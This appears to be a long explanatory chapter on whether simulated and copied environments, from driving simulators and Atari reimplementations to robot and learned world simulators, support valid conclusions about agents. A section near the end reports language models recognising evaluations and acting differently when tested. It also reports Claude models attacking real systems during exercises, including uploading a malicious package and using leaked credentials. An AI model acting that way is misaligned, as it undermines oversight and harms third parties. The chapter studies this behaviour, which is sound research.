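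Manufacturers also have to show that their tests cover the conditions they designed the vehicle for. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, which sells tools for this purpose, quotes a requirement to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind a claim of reasonable coverage. The manufacturer therefore proposes the measure and the target, and the authority judges whether they are adequate. A million scenes from the van program would cover gaps of 15 to 40 meters thoroughly but include no cyclists.

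A simulator that closely matches reality in some scenarios may not match it in others. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reports that earlier UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared. The 23 runs at GoMentum could support using that simulator to choose further tests with a hesitating pedestrian at the same intersection. A manufacturer that wanted to use it for cyclists in heavy rain would need new comparisons, or a good argument that the old ones still apply.

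## When a copied or updated environment is no longer the same test

Evidence that a simulator matches a test track applies only to the version that engineers compared with the track. An update may change how the simulated car brakes, and a rewrite for faster hardware may change much more. Researchers who test agents in games and robot tasks have the same problem. They may train an agent in one version of an environment, test it in another, and compare its score with a published score from a third.

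### Three standards of sameness

Suppose a researcher rewrites a game and wants to know whether the copy can stand in for the original. Researchers use three standards of fidelity, listed here from strictest to loosest:

- *Frame equality*: the same actions from the same start produce the same frames, rewards and endings.
- *Policy transfer*: a policy trained in one version behaves and scores about the same in the other.
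- *Learning parity*: agents that learn from scratch improve at a similar rate and reach similar scores in both versions, and the training algorithms rank in the same order.

A copy can have learning parity but fail the stricter standards. Suppose a version of Pong reverses the joystick, so that "up" moves the paddle down. An untrained network has no built-in link between an action and a direction, so its learning curves in the two versions differ only by chance. But the same actions produce different frames as soon as the paddle moves, and an agent trained in the original steers away from the ball and loses nearly every point.

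Even a copy that matches the original frame for frame in ordinary play may respond differently to an intervention. Amidar's enemies probably follow a lookup table, and a copy could replace the table with a rule that traces the same loops. The two versions would look identical until an experimenter moved an enemy off its loop, because the enemy would jump back only in the original. An experimenter can check for this by making the same edit in both versions, if the original allows it.

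### Toybox and JAXtari compared with the originals

Tosch and colleagues knew that Toybox, their set of three rewritten Atari games, would not match the originals frame for frame. They had no source code, and the few written descriptions of the games contain errors. The Atari manual for Breakout, for example, mentions a row of bricks that doesn't exist. They asked experienced players for feedback but didn't consider it sufficient, because people and neural networks are sensitive to different details. So they tuned the games until trained agents performed about as well as in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE).

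To check the result, Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents for each game with each of three algorithms (A2C, ACKTR and PPO). Each agent trained for 50 million steps and then played 30 test games. They judged the scores "sufficiently similar" and the algorithms' rankings roughly equivalent, but set no numerical threshold. Three algorithms can rank in only six orders, so even an unrelated game would match the original's order by chance one time in six. If the researchers tuned the games with these same algorithms, a fourth algorithm would have been a stronger test.

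The number of agents matters because chance can strongly affect training. One ACKTR agent averaged less than 2 points in every Breakout trial, and with only one agent per algorithm, a run like that could have reversed the ranking. The Space Invaders scores from Toybox and ALE aren't comparable because Toybox contains only the first level, while the agents in ALE continued to later levels, which vary considerably.

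For JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues also aimed for learning parity, but they checked the rules of each game as well. Their procedure has four stages:

1. A language model writes a specification of the game from ALE's documentation and the original manuals.
2. A second model looks for rules in the specification that are missing from the code, and for code that matches no rule.
3. People review the matches. They also play the original and the copy side by side to find out whether the unexplained code reflects something real.
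4. PPO agents train in both versions, and the researchers compare their learning curves.

In Frostbite, reversing the direction of an ice row normally removes a block from the player's igloo. The second model found code that turns off this penalty once the igloo is complete, a rule missing from the specification. A person confirmed the rule by playing the original game. The opposite error is harder to catch. If a manual describes something the game doesn't contain, as the Breakout manual does, a copy that includes it will pass both automated checks, and only the human review can expose the mistake.

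Delfosse and colleagues compared learning curves for 15 games, with three training runs per game. They report similar curves and final scores of the same order of magnitude. The score comparison is loose, since 200 and 900 could count as the same order of magnitude. They also report that agents found the same shortcuts in both versions of some games, including Kangaroo, which is more useful for research on shortcuts.

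They also state that small differences in implementation or random numbers prevent a policy from transferring directly between independent simulators. A result from JAXtari is therefore about agents trained in JAXtari. If such an agent follows the opponent's paddle in Pong, this suggests PPO tends to learn that shortcut in games like Pong, but doesn't show that a particular agent trained on the original game learned it. To find out, an experimenter would have to freeze the opponent in the original game, which HackAtari makes possible. Testing an ALE agent in an altered JAXtari game would not work, because the agent might fail even in the unaltered JAXtari game.

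### Stricter tests of a copy

Researchers can apply stricter standards when they have the original's source code or complete rules. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had a language model rewrite environments to run faster. They compared five copies with their originals frame by frame, over 100 episodes each, using the same seeds and actions. Four matched exactly, and the fifth, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, matched to within 0.001 at each step.

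They then tested policy transfer in both directions, with ten training runs each. These are the average results for three of the environments. The scores for Pokémon battles are shares of games won, and the margin is the largest difference that Karten and colleagues would accept as equivalent:

| Environment | Trained in | Score in reference | Score in copy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | reference | 28.04 | 28.01 | 1 |
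| Pong | copy | 28.22 | 28.23 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | reference | 1,389 | 1,398 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah | copy | 1,133 | 1,026 | 100 |
| Pokémon battles | reference | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.02 |
| Pokémon battles | copy | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.02 |

Karten and colleagues conclude that every copy is equivalent to its reference, but for HalfCheetah agents trained in the copy, the average scores differ by 107 points, which exceeds the 100-point margin. Scores varied by about 600 points between training runs, so the difference may be due to chance, but the test doesn't show equivalence because it can't rule out a real difference.

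The Pokémon results show that even when policies transfer between two simulators, training in one may produce better policies than training in the other. Each agent won equally often in both versions, but agents trained in the copy won 41 percent of their games, while those trained in the reference won 31 percent. Karten and colleagues define the gap between two simulators as the difference in quality between policies trained in each. Their equivalence test doesn't measure this gap, because it compares how the same policy performs in both simulators. The difference in win rates may come from how the training ran rather than from the rules of the game.

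A stronger policy may reach states that the test policies never visited and expose new differences between the two versions of the environment. The gap in coverage is larger for experiments that edit the state, because an edit can create states that no policy can reach. Tests of individual functions can cover such states, and they also find errors efficiently. In the Pokémon copy, tests of single components caught 68 percent of the bugs, while comparisons of complete episodes caught 8 percent.

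### One name for several tasks

An updated environment is also a copy, though it usually keeps its name. Under Gymnasium's convention, any change to an environment's behavior should come with a new version number, so "Ant-v4" should identify one task (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024).

An environment can change while its name stays the same. In the Ant environment, a four-legged robot learns to walk in the physics engine MuJoCo. Older versions give the agent 111 numbers, including contact forces, and subtract a penalty for strong contacts from the reward. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) warned that Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, wrongly set these forces to zero when it ran with MuJoCo 2.0. According to the GitHub report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, this also changed the reward. Two researchers could therefore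 both report results for Ant-v3 after training their agents on different rewards.

Version 4 made the contact forces optional and left them out by default:

| Task | Engine or setting | Numbers observed | Contact forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-v3 | MuJoCo before 2.0 | 111 | real values |
| Ant-v3 | MuJoCo 2.0 with the bug | 111 | all zero |
| Ant-v4 | default | 27 | left out |
| Ant-v4 | contact forces on | 111 | real values |

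The developers chose this default because agents seemed to learn better without the forces. In a discussion reposted as Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, one of them conceded that the comparison was flawed because the two conditions used different reward functions.

The confusion continued in 2026, when *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* listed Ant-v4 with 27 observed numbers and *Repetition as Reinforcement* listed it with 111. The second paper may have used the optional setting or copied the figure from an older description, so a reader can't tell from the name and version number which task its agents learned.

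The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes several other errors that version 5 fixed. One robot's left foot had more than twice the friction of its right. Some tasks rewarded the robot for a healthy posture even when its posture was unhealthy, and correcting this led to faster learning. A change to Ant and two humanoid tasks also made training 5 to 7 percent faster. These changes are improvements, but they make scores from versions 4 and 5 hard to compare.

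The physics engine also has its own versions. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo*, the engine's exact behavior changes slightly between releases because the order of calculations changes. Some differences are larger. In a GitHub discussion, a user who ran one task with several releases found that collisions stopped working from version 3.0.0. The engine's developers attributed this to the task's model, not the engine.

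Version 2 of the robot suite Meta-World tripled the size of the state and completely rewrote the rewards. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives these changes as one reason its scores were lower than those in earlier work. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) changed some physics settings when it reimplemented an existing suite for speed, and it capped contact points in its humanoid tasks at eight.

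In Gymnasium's Atari games, version 4 carries out every action as chosen, while version 5 randomly repeats the previous action instead a quarter of the time. If an agent has memorized a route with ten changes of direction, the probability that all ten begin on time in version 5 is only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent. The agent could do well in version 4 and fail in version 5, even though the game's rules are the same. The JAXtari agents trained without random repeats, so their scores aren't comparable with ALE scores under the version 5 default.

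### A change in the moon

An environment can change even when its code and version number stay the same. PulseAugur's *NetHack ML model performance plummets 40% due to mysterious bug* describes a case from 2024, when Bartłomiej Cupiał and Maciej Wołczyk were working with a neural network that played NetHack, a dungeon game with text graphics. The network's usual score of about 5,000 points suddenly fell to about 3,000, and it stayed low even after the researchers went back to older code, restored their earlier software and rebuilt the whole system.

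The agent's score fell 40 percent because of a full moon. NetHackWiki's *Time* explains that NetHack works out the phase of the moon from the computer's clock and changes its play accordingly. A full moon gives the player slightly better luck, so the game was, if anything, a little easier. Restoring old software couldn't help because the change depended on the date.

NetHack divides the lunar month into eight phases, so about one test day in eight falls on a full moon. A researcher who tests one agent on Monday and another on Friday could mistake the moon's effect for a difference between the agents. The game also rereads the date whenever it restores a save, so two branches from the same save can start under different moon phases if the experimenter runs them on different days. Setting the clock to a fixed date before every run solves both problems.

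### Driving simulators that disagree

Driving simulators are supposed to represent the same roads and physics, so a car that fails in one should fail in another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem et al., 2020) tested this with two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The simulated car had a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, and the scene was a straight road with one person crossing from the right. A search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed.

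The search found dangerous cases in both simulators, but the same cases often led to different movements and different safety violations. The only diagnosis that held in both was that the system tends to fail when the car travels faster than 72 kilometers per hour. An engineer with only one simulator couldn't have told this finding from the ones that didn't carry over.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) give the example of a lane-keeping system on a 70-meter road with three curves. The car stays in its lane in the Udacity simulator but leaves it in Donkey and BeamNG. For their main experiments, they searched for roads on which such systems fail, then reran a sample of the failures in simulators not used in the search. They counted a failure as valid only if it happened in all five reruns in every one of those simulators.

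On average, 47 percent of the failures were valid when the search used one simulator, and 70 percent were valid when it ran every road in two simulators and favored roads on which they agreed. The 47 percent probably understates how well the simulators agree, because a failure that occurs nine times out of ten in every simulator would be confirmed by all ten reruns only about 35 percent of the time. Agreement also doesn't prove that a defect is real, because simulators can share errors. Udacity and Donkey, for instance, both use the Unity game engine and treat cars as rigid bodies.

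Repeated runs in a single simulator can also give different results. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though nothing has changed. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, move randomly even when the seed is the same. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run at the same time as other causes of flakiness.

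In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that flaky tests were common in the two open-source simulators they studied. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5 percent of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and discarded them. Discarding flaky tests can bias the results because it tends to remove borderline cases, where the car only just passes or fails and a small random difference is most likely to change the verdict.

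Flakiness also makes single comparisons unreliable. If a car fails in 30 percent of runs of one scenario, two identical runs give different results 42 percent of the time. So an experimenter who moves a parked van and sees a safe run become a collision has learned very little, and needs many runs with the van in each position.

### When the measuring tools affect the run

Researchers usually have to connect extra software to a simulator to read its state or control it, and this software can affect what happens. Borg and colleagues tested a pedestrian-warning system in two simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. PreScan and the system were synchronized, but Pro-SiVIC sent a message every 40 milliseconds whether or not the system was ready, and the system missed about one in five. At 72 kilometers per hour, a car moves 0.8 meters between messages, or 1.6 meters if one is lost. The researchers counted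 any pass within 1 meter as a near miss, so a lost message could hide one. They therefore ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result, and they concluded that the lost messages had not affected their findings.

*A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing of automated driving* (2021) ran one intersection scenario ten times in each of several setups. In one case, the car left its route and drove in a circle. The paper names the car's controller and the message interface as possible causes.

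Tools can have subtler effects. A monitoring program that draws a random number from the simulator's generator shifts all later draws, and saving and restoring NetHack makes the game check the date. An experimenter can detect such effects with a *null edit*, which follows the whole procedure (pausing the run, exporting the state, writing it back and resuming) without changing any values. If the simulator is deterministic, the result should exactly match an untouched run. Otherwise, the experimenter can compare many runs with and without the null edit.

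A research report should contain enough detail for someone else to rebuild the test. For an experiment that freezes the opponent in Pong, the record might look like this:

```
game         Pong, version 5, with the versions of ALE, Gymnasium and HackAtari
settings     4 frames per action, 25% repeated actions, 84 × 84 gray picture
start        snapshot file, seeds for game and agent, date on the clock
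edit         opponent held still while the ball approaches the agent
controls     30 untouched runs and 30 runs with a null edit
edited runs  30, with the score of each
```

JAXtari's scripts automatically log the game, modification, seed, software version and hardware. For Ant, the record should also include the number of observed values and whether contact forces were on, because the version number doesn't determine either.

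### Old suites on new computers

A complete record helps only if the old software still runs. Gymnasium keeps versions 2 and 3 of its MuJoCo tasks for reproducing past work, but offers limited support for them and no longer includes version 1. Toybox's developers list Python 3.7 as the newest version confirmed to work. The most recent update to CausalWorld's code was in November 2022, according to an index of open-source projects.

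Delfosse and colleagues tried to compare JAXtari with CuLE, a 2020 system that ran Atari games on graphics processors, but couldn't get CuLE to work. It depends on long-outdated versions of its supporting software, and other users had reported that it failed to build even in the containers its developers provided. A researcher can port an old suite to current software, but the port is a new copy and needs its own fidelity checks. Porting is best done while the old version still runs somewhere, because afterward researchers can compare the port only with published scores.

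## What control costs in realism and variety of tasks

Even a copy of Pong that matches the original frame for frame supports conclusions only about Pong. Researchers usually want to know something broader, such as whether a robot will drop heavy parcels. Suppose an experimenter doubles the mass of a simulated parcel and the robot drops it more often. To conclude that a real robot would also drop heavier parcels more often, the experimenter needs four premises:

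1. The variable has a real counterpart, so simulated mass does what mass does in a warehouse.
2. The agent treats the simulated parcel as it would treat a real one.
3. The chosen values matter in practice, so the warehouse handles parcels that heavy.
4. Nothing left out of the simulator would reverse the effect.

### Variables with a real counterpart

Some settable variables exist only inside a program, such as the chemistry in Alchemy. Others are real, but experimenters can't change them outside a simulator. A laboratory that builds the TriFinger robot can give it a heavier block but can't weaken gravity. Ahmed and colleagues concede that free intervention in CausalWorld partly conflicts with transfer to the real robot, because transfer is possible only for tasks limited to variables the robot can physically act on.

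A claim about a training method can hold even if the simulator is unrealistic. Freezing the opponent in Pong shows that training on the score can leave an agent dependent on the wrong cue. Finding out whether the same method has the same effect in a warehouse robot requires a separate test.

Researchers can also build a real system and have a computer set some of its variables. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two. One is a small wind tunnel with fans and barometers, where the computer can set 21 of 32 variables. The other is a light tunnel with a colored light source, two rotating polarizers, light sensors and a camera, where the computer can set 32 of 41 variables. The physics is simple enough for the researchers to say which variables affect which, and they checked these links with randomized experiments.

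In one test, they fitted linear models to predict a light sensor's reading. A model that used only the settings of the light source, which cause the reading, was the most stable when they changed other parts of the machine. Models with extra variables were more accurate on the training data but did worse once an intervention affected those variables. The same pattern appeared in the simulated sand-and-grass maze.

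Researchers still use the light tunnel as a benchmark, for example in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026). But the chambers test methods of prediction and causal inference, not agents. They also have no snapshots. The outside air pressure affects every barometer, and an experimenter can't restore it to an earlier value.

### Whether a robot policy accepts the simulated scene

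A policy trained on real camera pictures may fail in a simulator because the simulated pictures look wrong. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot setups. The policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colors, but it succeeded 29.3 percent of the time with one set of colors adjusted to match real video.

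To make the simulated arm move like the real one, they replayed recorded actions and adjusted the joints' stiffness and damping until the arm followed the recorded path. To make the scene look right, they put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm. Matching only some parts of the scene didn't improve the results, possibly because the matched parts clashed with the rest.

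A developer mostly wants to know which of several policies is better. Li and colleagues therefore defined a measure called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). With R for a policy's real success rate and N for the number of policies:

```
violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j|  if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order
                = 0            otherwise
MMRV            = (1/N) · Σ_i  (largest violation of policy i)
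```

Swapping two policies that really succeed 80 and 78 percent of the time costs 0.02, while swapping policies at 80 and 30 percent costs 0.5. These are the averages for six policies on three kinds of task:

| Basis for predicting real success | MMRV | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| Simulation with randomized appearance | 0.143 | 0.778 |
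| Simulation with matched appearance | 0.056 | 0.924 |

The simulation did much better than the held-out recordings, but the comparison was fairly easy. Three of the six policies were the same model at different stages of training, including the very beginning, and a simulator needs little realism to rank an almost untrained policy near the bottom.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested SIMPLER under harder conditions, comparing five newer policies on a real robot arm and in three simulators, with several kinds of change to the scene or the instruction. SIMPLER's average correlation with real success was 0.402, and its MMRV was 0.128. The robot, tasks and policies all differed from those of 2024, so the drop doesn't have a single explanation. It shows that good agreement for one group of policies may not carry over to the next.

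The same comparison measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the simulator puts the policies in the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. The averages were 0.400 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.700 for REALM. With only five policies, a random order scores 0.7 or higher about 12 percent of the time, so the result for any one kind of change is weak evidence. The real ranking is also uncertain, because it is based on five runs per task for each policy and kind of change, or about 45 runs over nine tasks. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

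Some of the disagreement arose because the policies had not been adapted to the simulator. After a little extra training on data from REALM, the average rank correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator was worse at showing which changes do the most harm than it had been with none, probably because the policies had overfitted to its simple scenes. The researchers chose the best amount by comparing with the same real runs, so the gain may be smaller for new policies.

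### Language models that recognize a test

A language model agent may know it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often recognize evaluations. Their benchmark measures how reliably each model does so and how easy each evaluation is to recognize.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a simple classifier to tell test prompts from ordinary ones by reading a model's internal activity. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would pick out the test more than 70 percent of the time in all six models studied, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects what the models do. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment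 of a frontier model because the model referred to being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as a simulated one. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

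Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. To test this, its researchers applied the branching procedure used with snapshots to a conversation, restarting the model from points in the record after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the reasoning as biased toward continuing the task, and says it relied too heavily on the model's own statements to infer what the model believed.

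In another incident, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded it was a complete replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped attacking. When the researchers restarted it, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so stopping was not its typical behavior.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that their environment was simulated. The result therefore can't show what these models would do in a real system, and Anthropic is cautious about generalizing from it.

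Experimenters can also vary apparent realism, giving the agent the same task with weak, mixed and strong signs that its actions have real consequences and measuring how its behavior changes. If the behavior stays the same across this range, the second premise becomes more credible. Mythos 5's behavior stayed much the same until the evidence left no doubt that the consequences were real, so a test with ambiguous evidence could have misrepresented how it would behave in a system it knew to be real.

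### Values that occur in practice

An experimenter can make almost any agent fail by choosing extreme enough settings. CausalWorld tests policies with gravity between 4 and 7 meters per second squared, while gravity on Earth is about 9.8. Failure in that range hardly matters for a policy that will run in a factory, though the test can still measure how well the policy adapts to forces it hasn't encountered.

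Li, Hsu and colleagues chose more realistic values when they varied the mass of an empty can, the friction of the gripper and the friction of drawer joints. Across plausible values, success rates changed by at most 15 percent, and the simulator still predicted real results well. Basing the range on measurements of the real setting and reporting the result at each value, instead of one average, would be safer still. A reader who knows that a warehouse handles parcels of up to 5 kilograms could then ignore the results for 20-kilogram parcels.

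A test may also omit the values that matter. Anthropic reports that before the incidents it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Each condition was easy to create on its own.

### What the simulator leaves out

Suppose a simulated table is perfectly still, and doubling a block's mass lowers a robot's success from 80 to 70 percent. The real table vibrates half the time, and light blocks then slide away. While it vibrates, doubling the mass raises success from 40 to 60 percent. The average real effect is:

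```
0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (+20) = +5 percentage points
```

The simulated result is correct for a still table, but its sign is wrong for the real one.

These numbers are invented, but a real comparison of robot simulators found a similar reversal. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* ranked the kinds of change by how much they harmed each policy, with 0 for the least harmful kind and 1 for the most harmful. These are the averages over the policies:

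| Change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the scene | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.241 | 0.473 | 0.031 |
| Layout of objects | 0.679 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.297 |

Replacing objects harmed performance on the real robot more than moving them did, but an experimenter who had only VLA-Arena would conclude the opposite. SIMPLER had no tests with unfamiliar objects, so an experimenter couldn't use it to compare the two.

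A detail missing from a simulation can be very small and still affect the results. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested a method meant to recover the hidden causes of pictures taken in the light tunnel, namely the three color settings and the two polarizer angles. The researchers also trained a small network to produce realistic artificial pictures from the same settings. The method's recovered values matched the true ones with a score of 0.891 on the artificial pictures, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.285 on the real ones. The likely reason is that the artificial pictures lacked the noise in the real ones, which came from sensor errors and a light source that flickers 2,000 times a second.

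They point out that only failure on such a simple system is really informative. A method that fails on the light tunnel will probably fail on harder systems too, but one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere.

Nobody can list everything a simulator omits, so this premise can never be certain. An experimenter can strengthen it by repeating a few of the simulated interventions on the real system, as researchers did with a driving system on a test track and with a real robot finger. A result about the direction of an effect, such as "heavier is worse", depends less on the simulator's accuracy than a result about its size. But the vibrating table example shows that even the direction needs checking.

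### How many tasks come with settable state

Realism is only part of the price of control. Someone also has to name the variables in every task and write the code that lets an experimenter change them. These are the main suites, ordered by number of tasks:

| Suite | Games or task families | What an experimenter can set | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 60 games | states that play has already produced | any step |
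| Jericho | 54 games in TALES | states that play has already produced | any step |
| JAXtari | over 45 games | named variables and game rules | variables at any step, rules before the game |
| HackAtari | over 33 games | decoded bytes of memory | any step |
| C-Procgen | 16 games | named settings | between episodes |
| Animal-AI | 10 categories of test | objects and scheduled events | before an episode |
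| CausalWorld | 8 task generators | physical variables, positions and goals | any step |
| Toybox | 3 games | named variables | any step |

The two largest suites run existing games written for human players. These suites offer the least control because most of their state is unlabeled. Rewriting a game produces labeled state, but someone has to reimplement the whole game. For JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues rewrote each game's movement, collisions, scoring, endings and drawing code by hand.

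JAXtari shows that control now requires giving up less variety, since it has 15 times as many games as Toybox and offers deeper access to their state. Language models can now do part of the writing and checking. But the 15 games that JAXtari's developers compared with the originals cover only six kinds of fast-moving game, with no board games or gambling. The full set is also less varied than its size might suggest, because every game uses the same joystick and a small two-dimensional screen. Similarly, CausalWorld's eight task families share one robot and one set of blocks.

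Ahmed and colleagues compared CausalWorld with seven other suites and listed only CausalWorld as having an interface for interventions. They left out Toybox, which already had one. They also listed CausalWorld, but not the Atari games, as resembling the real world. Few suites combine an interface for interventions with this realism, and CausalWorld does so only for tasks that involve building shapes with blocks.

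### Do designers expose only what they already suspect?

An agent may depend on a cue that no designer thought to make adjustable. A suite with ten prepared modifications can reveal only the shortcuts those modifications disturb, so an agent that passes all ten may look more robust than it is.

This objection applies more when experimenters can only choose from a menu of modifications than when they can set the complete state. The complete state includes every variable that affects what happens next in the game, whether or not anyone suspects that an agent uses it. An experimenter can change each variable in turn, without a hypothesis, and see which ones alter the agent's behavior. Changing one variable at a time misses cues that matter only in combination. Twenty variables with two values each give 190 pairs of variables to test and more than a million complete settings.

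Controlled tests have also revealed dependencies that people weren't looking for. Li, Hsu and colleagues noticed Octo-Base's sensitivity to arm colors while they were adjusting the simulator. To check whether the effect also occurred on the real robot, they covered its arm with several kinds of gift wrap. As in the simulator, Octo-Base's performance fell more than that of another policy, RT-1-X. In the wind tunnel, changing how often a barometer sampled the pressure made a neural network fail to work out the position of a hatch.

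The objection is hardest to answer when the simulator doesn't contain the cue. If every simulated warehouse has a dry floor, varying the simulator's settings won't reveal that a robot can't cope with a puddle. To discover that, someone has to think of adding puddles or collect data from places that have them.

### Simulators learned from video

A learned world simulator is a neural network trained on large amounts of data, often video, to predict what comes next, so its designers have less to specify in advance. Google DeepMind's *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) turns a written description into a world a user can move through. It generates 24 frames per second, basing each one on the description, the earlier frames and the user's actions. If the training videos contain enough puddles, the model may be able to produce one without anyone having programmed water.

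An ordinary driving simulator has a variable for the position of a parked van, which an experimenter can change from 15 meters to 18. Genie 3 has no explicit three-dimensional model of the scene, and none of the numbers in its network is labeled "distance to van". A user can type that a van appears or that it starts to rain, which the developers describe as a way to create "what if" scenarios. But the user can't move the van exactly three meters farther away, and has no guarantee that the rest of the scene will stay the same, so a written request can easily become a fat-hand intervention.

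Genie 3's memory also limits the experiments it can support. Its worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and its visual memory reaches back about one minute. Suppose an experimenter tests an agent's memory by hiding a ball behind a wall and letting the agent return after two minutes. If Genie 3 no longer generates the ball, the agent's failure to find it is not evidence of poor memory.

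Waymo (2026) has adapted Genie 3 for driving and added more control. Its engineers can specify the road layout, the state of traffic lights and the behavior of other road users. They can also take a recorded drive and generate what the cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances) would have shown if the car had driven differently. They can create rare scenes, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, from a written prompt alone.

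So some variables in a learned simulator can have labels, but they are inputs to the network, not the state from which it computes the next moment. The experimenter has to check that a generated pedestrian appears in the requested place and that nothing else changed, whereas an ordinary simulator puts the pedestrian where the program specifies. The generated lidar data could help with this check. Waymo's announcement shows examples of scenes that follow a requested layout but doesn't report how often or how closely generated scenes do so.

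### Editing a learned simulator's hidden numbers

If the labels are missing, researchers can try to find which combinations of hidden numbers function as a variable. In August 2026, Liu and Chen tried this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, using a very small world where two discs move around a flat arena and collide. Their learned model carries 192 hidden numbers from one step to the next. They wanted to change one disc's velocity by editing those numbers once, then let the model continue on its own.

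They first showed the model many pairs of runs that were identical until one disc's velocity changed. Subtracting the hidden numbers in each pair gave 1,024 differences, and from these they extracted a few directions that accounted for most of the variation. They then fitted a formula that takes the discs' current state and the requested change and returns how far to move along each direction. With z for the hidden numbers, U for the directions and c for the amounts, the edit is:

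```
z_new = z + U·c
```

After the edit, the model had to run for 12 steps without new observations. To pass, its predictions had to match what the ordinary simulator computed for the changed velocity, and quantities the edit shouldn't affect had to stay the same. As controls, the researchers tried no edit, a random edit of the same size, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong moment. An intended edit counted as specific only if it worked better than these controls. The researchers scored runs with and without collisions separately and required success on both in at least two of three trained models.

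Four directions were enough, but one or two were not. Liu and Chen then held the procedure fixed and applied it to three newly trained models. Two passed and the third failed, succeeding in 97 percent of the cases with collisions but only 71 percent of those without.

Changes of position did not pass. The intended edit met the basic accuracy test, but so did both controls, a random edit and no edit at all, so the result was no evidence that the edit had moved the disc.

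The four directions differ between trained models, and they are not four labeled variables. After a single step, nearly all of the edit's effect had spread to the other hidden numbers. An experimenter can use the directions to change what happens next, but reading the velocity from them doesn't reveal the rest of the state.

The method also relied on an ordinary simulator with labeled velocities to supply the pairs of runs and the correct answers. For a world like Genie 3's, researchers would need another source of both. They could perhaps film matched scenes or render them with a game engine, but the edits would then be most trustworthy for variables someone had already labeled.
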